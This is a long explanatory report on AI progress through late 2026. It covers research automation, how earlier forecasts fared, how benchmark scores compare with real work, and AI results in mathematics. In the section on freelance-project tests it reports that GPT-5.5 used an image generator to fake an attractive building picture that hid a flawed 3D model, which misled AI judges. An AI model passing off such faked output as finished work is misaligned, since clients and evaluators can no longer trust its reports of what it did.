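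In the growth model, agent-workdays are part of the research input, R. If a company runs three times as many agents and its models improve no faster, its return on research has fallen. OpenAI attributes even the sharp fall in its pretraining loss in 2026 mostly to factors other than AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that benchmarks may not reflect real automation either. They propose tracking several other quantities, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital.

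### Where the agents stall

METR's expenditure horizon avoids the problem by comparing what agents and people achieve for the same money. On the NanoGPT speedrun, $10,000 of human work would bring a gain of about 4% at the usual rate, while the best model achieved 1.5% for the same amount.

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the apples it can reach and leaves the higher ones for people. Adding more robots of the same height doesn't help much, but a taller robot can reach more apples, just as newer models got further on the speedrun than older ones. By this analogy, the loop depends much more on how quickly models improve than on how many agents a company runs.

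People have already found many of the easy improvements to the speedrun, and models do better on some problems that have had less attention. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation task, but still fail most complex debugging problems. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This result matters more than another rise in the amount of code models write, because AI research could still need people partly for their judgement about what to try next.

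An acceleration could also stay narrow. The loop depends only on the skills that improve algorithms, most of which software can test easily. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider runaway improvement in programming, mathematics and similar fields more likely in the near term than runaway improvement in every field. Skills that depend on scarce data or slow feedback could keep improving at their old pace, unless the narrow systems discover something more general, such as a way to learn from very few examples. If the acceleration did stay narrow, a faster loop at Anthropic would bring forward the date when AI outperforms every programmer but hardly change the date for nurses or managers.

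## How well have past extrapolations of AI progress done?

Forecasters who extended measured trends in AI have come close on many benchmark scores, and several of their largest errors were underestimates of progress. They have been less accurate about AI's effects outside the tests. Older forecasts about processor speeds, driverless cars and radiologists were more clearly wrong, for reasons that could also apply to extrapolations of AI progress.

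The table compares dated forecasts with what had happened by December 2026. *AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Ajeya Cotra is a forecaster who now works at METR.

| Forecast | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Month-long software tasks between late 2028 and early 2031 | Open, but running early |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superhuman programmer in March 2027, superintelligence by early 2028 | Open; about 70–90% of the predicted pace by August |
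| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated programmer in 2031, superintelligence in 2034 | Open, but the group now expects both sooner |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers during 2027 | Open |
| Press reports, August 2025 | A slowdown after GPT-5 | Wrong |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Longest time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | At least 16 hours by April |
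| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every task by 2047 and in every occupation by 2116 | Open |

### Forecasts that were too cautious

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) extrapolated METR's seven-month doubling time to estimate when AI could complete tasks that take people one working month, or 167 hours. The researchers chose a month partly because new employees start to become useful after about that long, so an AI with such a horizon might learn the context of a job as a person does. A later version of the paper narrowed the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. It also gave a date of 2027 based on the faster trend of 2024–2025, but the researchers had little confidence in that trend because it came from only seven models.

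So far the faster trend has been more accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought the best models to about 4 hours by April 2026, and doubling every four months would have brought them to about 10 hours. METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, and even the low end of its interval was 8.5 hours.

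Cotra knew about the faster trend and still guessed too low. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours for the end of 2026, so in January Cotra raised the forecast to 24, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead, far more than METR's tasks could measure at the time.

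Cotra's 2020 model, which estimated when developers could afford to train an AI powerful enough to transform the economy, was much too cautious. According to a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on spending and chip prices but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold gain and 200% to a 243-fold gain. The 30% came mainly from a study of an old image-recognition task on which researchers had already found the easy improvements.

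People predicting a plateau did worse. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, New Scientist reported that progress seemed to be slowing, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* replied that critics were comparing GPT-5 with rivals a few months old, but had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. One of New Scientist's examples was a general-knowledge test on which GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 86% and GPT-5 only a few points more, but GPT-5 could have gained at most 14 points over GPT-4. On a programming test with more room for improvement, GPT-4 Turbo had scored 2.8% and GPT-5 scored 65%. Eight months after the headlines, Mythos Preview's time horizon was more than four times GPT-5's.

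AI specialists were also surprised in 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR estimated that Anthropic's speed-up was about 2 times.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

In the *AI 2027* scenario, coding agents speed up AI research so much that AI passes the human level in mid-2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits a 2021 forecast by the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, with getting most of the next four years right, though the wave of AI propaganda he expected didn't arrive. His co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so even Kokotajlo gave a later date about even odds at the time.

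The group checks its scenario by comparing the pace of real developments with the pace the scenario predicted. If the scenario allows nine months for a development that takes twelve, the pace is 75%. In February 2026 the overall figure was about 65%. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70–90%. The section on coding automation in early 2026 had held up very well. But China hadn't merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the scenario's largest error was about how much the public would worry about AI.

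The group's own forecast dates moved later, then earlier. A new model in December 2025 gave typical dates of May 2031 for an automated programmer and July 2034 for superintelligence. 一色 (2026) attributes the delay to limits on power, data centres and chips in a Japanese trade article, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*. A few months later, Kokotajlo's median for the automated programmer moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

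The biggest change followed METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress there 1.7 times as fast as before, five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a company would rather rely on AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

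A forecast that moves several years later and then back again within twelve months deserves less trust than its exact dates suggest. Part of the movement comes from changes to the milestones being forecast, and its authors deserve credit for publishing their misses. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz says that many forecasters are only now correcting for evidence they should have accepted months ago, but he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

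### Close on benchmarks, wrong about the world

Forecasts for a single year are easier to score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers forecasts by 421 people, mostly early-career AI professionals who expected rapid progress.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
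| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

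The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half and expected far more public concern than there was. An outdated starting figure explains part of the revenue error. Many forecasters also assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19 billion from the correct starting point, but it grew 4.8-fold. Cotra, who came third, reports the same pattern in Planned Obsolescence, with forecasts somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

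People who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 were no better at predicting the following year's scores than those who expected it later. Accurate one-year forecasts are therefore weak evidence that someone is right about the next twenty years.

Other records are mixed. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as full hits. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027. Three were on track, four were still open or too early to judge, and one, that freely available models would fall away, was wrong.

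### What AI researchers expect

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that this date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, down from 2164.

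The 69-year gap is strange, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of it to the time needed for economic deployment, but the survey questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not employers adopted it. Respondents were also told to ignore the parts of a job where being human is an advantage, as in jury service. The 2116 date therefore leaves out the roles that most challenge the claim that AI could do any job better than any human.

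It is too early to judge either date. One prediction in the 2016 survey was that AI would write good high-school essays by 2026, but GPT-4 could do that in 2023. Sarma and colleagues warn that too few long-range forecasts have reached their target dates to show how reliable any forecaster is.

### Three forecasts that failed

Growth in processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, once looked as dependable as any trend in AI. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from about 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling roughly every two years. Intel expected its Pentium 4 design to reach about 10 gigahertz. At the old rate, desktop chips would have passed 3,000 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest ran at about 6 gigahertz.

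Clock speeds stopped rising because of heat. The power a transistor uses is roughly C·V²·f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. Each new generation made transistors about 0.7 times as wide, which cut C and V by the same factor and let f rise 1.4-fold. Each transistor then used half the power, and twice as many fitted into the same area, so the chip ran no hotter. By about 2004, engineers could hardly lower the voltage further because the transistors leaked too much current. With V fixed, raising f another 1.4-fold would leave each transistor using as much power as before, so packing in twice as many would double the heat. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead of raising clock speed, and computing power for a given price kept rising.

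Driverless cars never had such a clear trend. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing services by 2021, and Tesla's Elon Musk promised a coast-to-coast drive without human help by the end of 2017. Neither happened on time. The cars learned ordinary driving early, but safety depends on rare events. Going from one serious mistake every 100 miles to one every 100 million takes about 20 doublings of the distance between mistakes, and a good demonstration is evidence of only the first few. The technology arrived later and in fewer places. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by early 2026 it provided more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

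The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did get much better at reading scans, and hospitals now use it widely. But the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed about 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis, and demand for scans keeps growing. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

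### When trend lines beat judgement

Extrapolating trends has worked best over a year or two, for quantities with a long record and growing inputs. Many people whose Cybench forecasts were too low had relied on how hard the test looked instead of extrapolating from existing scores. The GPT-5 critics likewise gave their disappointment more weight than the measurements. Epoch AI also mentions a study in which biology experts and highly rated forecasters badly underestimated how much AI could help people with biological work.

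Knowing what drives a trend is more useful when the trend is about to break. An engineer who understood the voltage problem could have forecast clock speeds better than anyone who simply extended the trend line. In radiology, AI did get better at reading images, but that is only part of a radiologist's job. Extrapolation can also predict too little growth, as it did for AI revenue when growth sped up.

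By these standards, METR's trend is a reasonable guide to software tasks for the next year or so. It is a much weaker guide to progress after 2029, when money and chips become scarce, and to roles that involve more than software tasks.

### A straight line to a working year

How long would it take AI to get from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours? With a starting horizon h and a doubling time T, the answer is:

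time = T × log₂(2,000 / h)

For h = 16, that is almost exactly seven doublings. These would take about four years if each took seven months, or two and a half years if each took 129 days, which is close to METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023. The table starts from April 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared, and also shows results for the 89-day doubling time that METR found for the period since 2024.

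| Starting horizon | 7 months per doubling | 129 days | 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 hours (top of METR's interval) | April 2029 | February 2028 | July 2027 |
| 16 hours (METR's estimate) | April 2030 | September 2028 | December 2027 |
| 8.5 hours (bottom of the interval) | November 2030 | January 2029 | March 2028 |
| 4 hours (80% success) | June 2031 | June 2029 | June 2028 |

Changing the doubling rate moves the date in the 16-hour row by 28 months. At 129 days per doubling, moving from the top to the bottom of METR's interval changes the date by only 11 months. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human task times could make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low, which is 1.2 doublings, or five months at the 129-day rate.

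The choice of which humans to compare AI with matters more. In METR's comparison, experienced employees were 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors. If AI has to match a year of work by such employees, the projected date is another 10 to 18 months later at the same rate of progress. Naam argues that such projections greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can manage in real research work.

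The last few doublings may also be easier than the earlier ones. Cotra points out that most year-long software projects consist of pieces that take a few weeks each, which a team can do in parallel. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some copies might plan a project while others did the pieces, and the project's total length would hardly matter. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because people do better work when they understand the whole project. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that don't require that understanding might itself be a two-month task.

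## Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

Models with better benchmark scores usually do better at real work too, but their success rates there are much lower. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI finished fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In results published that July, the best agent completed about one in six freelance projects to a client's standard. Both figures had risen quickly. Models seem to be improving more slowly at completing tasks reliably than at completing them half the time, which matters for any job where mistakes have serious consequences.

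### What the tests leave out

A benchmark task usually comes with clear instructions, all the necessary files and a way to score the result. But suppose a manager asks an employee for "a better report on last year's sales". The employee has to find out what "better" means and who will read the report, ask a colleague why the March figures are missing, and remember that the director hated last year's charts. A program can't reliably score the finished report.

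*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives further reasons why benchmark scores overstate models' usefulness. Benchmark makers often choose questions that separate new models from old ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how either compares with a person. Developers also sometimes train a model to do well on a particular test.

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* discussed why billions of people still wrote their own emails, even though most emails take less than an hour to write and the best models could already do hour-long tasks about half the time. This is partly because the writer knows things about the recipient that nobody has written down.

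How much of this matters depends on whether software can check the work. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* argues that the most important question about a month-long task is whether it has a "test oracle", an automatic way to tell right answers from wrong ones. For month-long tasks that have one, the review predicts that some model will succeed half the time within five years.

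Even in programming, the automatic check can miss a lot. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real problem from an open-source project and runs tests on its repair. METR found in March 2026 that the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes go in, would reject roughly half of the repairs that passed. Code can pass every test and still be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions or break something the tests don't cover. The agents in METR's comparison got less feedback than a human contributor normally gets, so they might have fixed some of the rejected repairs if they had seen a reviewer's comments.

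A newer test, FrontierCode 2.0 from the coding company Cognition, scores code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports 46.2% for that model, and Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 the same month. Benchmark makers can therefore add some of the missing standards to a test, but it is much harder to include what a colleague knows, as in the example of the March figures.

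### Inside OpenAI and Google

The best evidence on real tasks comes from AI companies, which have begun to publish how often agents succeed at the work their own researchers give them. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares these figures with benchmark-based estimates. At OpenAI, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam raised the figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. At Google, the corresponding length was nine minutes.

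Naam's benchmark-based estimates for the same level of success were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long, and roughly six hours for Google, or 41 times as long. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict.

OpenAI's own figures broadly support this, with one important qualification. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates how often agents finished tasks on their own in March and October. The first two rows of the table give these estimates. The last two rows come from fitting METR's logistic curve to them, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoint of each group's range on a logarithmic scale.

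| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 h 15 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slightly slower than the 130 days that Epoch AI's index implies, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam's complaint about slow growth is therefore right for the 80% horizon but not the 50% horizon.

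The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. The calculation extrapolates a curve from long tasks to short ones, and if the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Such a change may explain some of the improvement since March.

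There are good arguments that the 33-fold gap is overstated. METR's own staff were 5 to 18 times as fast as outsiders who didn't know the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume one of its own researchers is doing the work, a task it counts as 16 minutes might count as two or three hours on METR's scale. Naam mentions a tenfold difference of this kind, which would reduce the gap to about threefold.

The nine-hour benchmark figure is also extrapolated from capability scores. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured by then was Claude Mythos Preview's, at about four hours, or 15 times OpenAI's figure. That comparison is a little unfair to Naam, since Mythos Preview is an older model from another company. But it suggests that unfamiliar code and uncertain extrapolation explain much of the gap.

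A fixed 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by less than two years, since it equals about five doublings at 130 days each. But if reliable performance doubles much more slowly than benchmark performance, the delay would grow every year, and moving the forecast's date by a fixed amount would not correct it. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish that reliable performance is doubling more slowly.

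AI often needs human help to complete long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. This figure doesn't measure how long the interventions took, so a one-line correction counts the same as an afternoon of repairs. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two claims can be consistent because the intern works under human direction.

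An AI agent also judged which sessions had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. If these failed more often than the rest, the September success rates are too high.

Success rates varied widely by type of task. In the November data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks launching them, and 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of the worst results were in programming, the field where benchmark scores look best. Researchers also complained that seemingly finished work could contain mistakes that took a lot of effort to correct.

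OpenAI asked the same researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. An assistant that fails half the time can still be very valuable if its user notices the failures quickly and the attempts take little of the user's time.

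At Google, AI and people also share the work. Tamindir's Turkish news report *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* says that AI writes more than 75% of the production code at Google DeepMind, but that only 11.9% of code changes in September 2026 involved very little human intervention. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI has automated some parts of AI research but has not significantly accelerated the whole process.

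### Does AI make developers faster?

Success rates don't show how much time a worker saves, because writing instructions and checking the results take time too. A randomised trial can measure the time saved directly. In METR's trial from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

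The best models at the time had time horizons of one to two hours. A model could therefore pass many hour-long tests and still slow down an expert who knew the project well, perhaps because the expert could fix a problem faster than they could explain it.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to how long the tasks took.

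METR (2026) doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without it. Among those who did join, 30–50% said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he or she avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without, which are the tasks that would have shown the largest benefit. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

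METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers pickier. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken, because they did other work while they waited.

METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the benefit and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, though it can't say by how much. The developers' eagerness to keep their tools is also weak evidence, because METR's first study showed that people can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them.

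### Two tests of paid work

Outside programming, two benchmarks are meant to test AI on work that people pay for, and their results look hard to reconcile. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a sales analysis. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the AI's result with a human's without knowing which is which.

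The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI on complete projects from the freelance platform Upwork. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the index, describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers in *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

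| Model | GDPval: equal to or better than a professional | RLI: automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 15.8% |

The GDPval scores are OpenAI's own, from December 2025 and April 2026. The RLI scores come from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, which created the index with Scale AI.

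GDPval and RLI test very different work. GDPval tasks mostly require documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models produce easily, and the task descriptions spell out what the result should contain. RLI's freelance projects include animation, audio, architecture and 3D models. They often require several files that have to fit together, and one bad file can make the whole project fail. An agent may write an excellent description of a ring but be unable to make a usable 3D model of it.

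The best score on the RLI has risen more than sixfold since the benchmark launched in October 2025, but better models are only part of the reason. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the newest agents worked with a second agent that played a demanding client, opened the files and sent back poor work. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, against $50 for the other models. The higher limit is still slightly below the median freelancer's fee.

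Fable 5 initially scored 16.1% on the 218 projects it had attempted before the US government restricted access to the model. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* notes that Fable 5 would still have led with 14.6% if it had failed all the remaining projects.

The RLI researchers also tried AI judges, which rated GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose actual 3D model was flawed. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which current agents do poorly.

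Neither test covers a whole job. The RLI leaves out projects that require talking with the client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) cautions that even high scores on these tests would not mean AI could automate a digital profession from end to end, because the tasks in both are so self-contained.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the best models in October 2026, earned 65% of the points on average. But a research plan that meets two-thirds of the requirements may still be useless. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

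### From succeeding half the time to succeeding nearly always

Most of the famous curves show 50% success, and few employers would keep someone who failed at half their tasks. A simple model shows how much shorter the tasks have to be for higher reliability. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. To finish a task twice as long, it has to get through the same risk twice, so its chance of success is squared. If T is its 50% horizon, its chance of success on a task of length t is:

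p = 2^(−t/T)

Solving for t gives t = T × log₂(1/p). The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 T, and the 99% horizon is 0.014 T. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable on tasks of about 14 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5, with its original 50% horizon of 289 minutes, did worse than this model predicts. The table compares the prediction with METR's fitted curve.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
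|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | about 7 seconds |

As Marcus complains, there are no data at 95% or 99% success, so the seven-second figure is unreliable. But the 27-minute figure is better supported, and it is less than a third of the prediction.

A likely reason is that the risk of failure isn't spread evenly. If Opus 4.5 could never do 16% of the tasks, however short, and failed at a constant rate on the rest, its 80% horizon would be almost exactly 27 minutes. This is only one explanation that fits, but if it were right, the agent would have no 99% horizon, because it could never succeed at more than 84% of tasks of any length. Splitting tasks into smaller steps wouldn't help, and the developers would have to fill the gaps in what the agent can do.

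OpenAI's data also contradict a constant failure rate. If the rate were constant, 46% success on tasks of two to four hours would imply roughly 0.46², or 21%, on tasks twice as long. The actual figure was 35%. One would expect this slower decline if agents repair some of their mistakes and if the tasks differ in ways that have little to do with length. On the RLI, according to 新智元, projects that took people longer weren't harder for AI.

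## How far has AI surpassed people in intellectual roles?

AI can now prove theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, and it diagnoses difficult written cases far more accurately than general doctors working alone. It is usually furthest ahead on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and it is much weaker at deciding which research is worth doing. AI has surpassed even the best people at some intellectual tasks, but nobody has shown that it can fill the whole role of a mathematician, doctor or researcher.

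### Theorems nobody could prove

*The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt put the best models at about the level of contest problems. That assessment was out of date by May, because an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September another OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. The Straits Times reports that this took 88 hours and thousands of agents working in parallel (*Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*).

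OpenAI then gave the same model about 4,000 open problems, many of which had gone unsolved for decades. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the model solved at least 372 of them, or about 9%, using on average the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by a public model. Only 127 solutions came with a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI later withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, and that none of the three had a Lean proof.

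Later in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room it takes to turn a needle, and people had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

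On 23 November Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP question. The theorem compares two quantities that depend on a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below them, they are:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

In larger grids, the determinant and the permanent are still sums of the same products, differing only in the determinant's minus signs. Because of those signs, adding a multiple of one row to another doesn't change the determinant, so a computer can simplify the grid first and finish a 20 × 20 one in a few thousand steps. The permanent of the same grid has about 2.4 billion billion products, and the best known shortcuts still take roughly twice as long for each extra row. The new theorem rules out a fast method that uses only additions and multiplications of ordinary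 numbers, by showing that the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Anthropic's proof is 70 pages long and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean, according to The Random Archivist in *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranks open math problems by how often papers mention them. It counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record was four in a year, so the pace was 16 times as high. Counterexamples, which can be a matter of trying enough cases, made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

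AI has surpassed the best person at proving or disproving many clearly stated conjectures. We can't be certain it would outperform people on every one, because OpenAI hasn't said which of the 4,000 problems its model failed to solve.

### What remains of the mathematician's role

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major open problems but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding.

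第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the reasoning behind a warning from 25 Fields medallists. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of progress because it usually took a new idea. Mathematicians then spent years lecturing on the solution, arguing about it and simplifying it, until students could learn it from a textbook. Students also develop research skills by solving problems. If companies try to maximise the number of solved problems, that number can rise without any of this happening.

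On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was found with Claude. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof-checking program, with no version that a person could follow. Lean confirmed that the hypothesis is true, but Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that mathematicians ask "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer this at all, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*. The proof soon shrank to 300,000 lines or fewer, and leading mathematicians are starting to understand it, as Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports.

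Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medalists' objections will become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he replies that standards of understanding have changed before. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. AI's proofs can also contain ideas that people use. One week after the Erdős result, researchers adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

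The declaration is mainly about companies' goals, so it isn't evidence that AI can't explain mathematics. Models may become excellent at that too. But Lean can't check whether an explanation is clear, so progress will be harder to measure.

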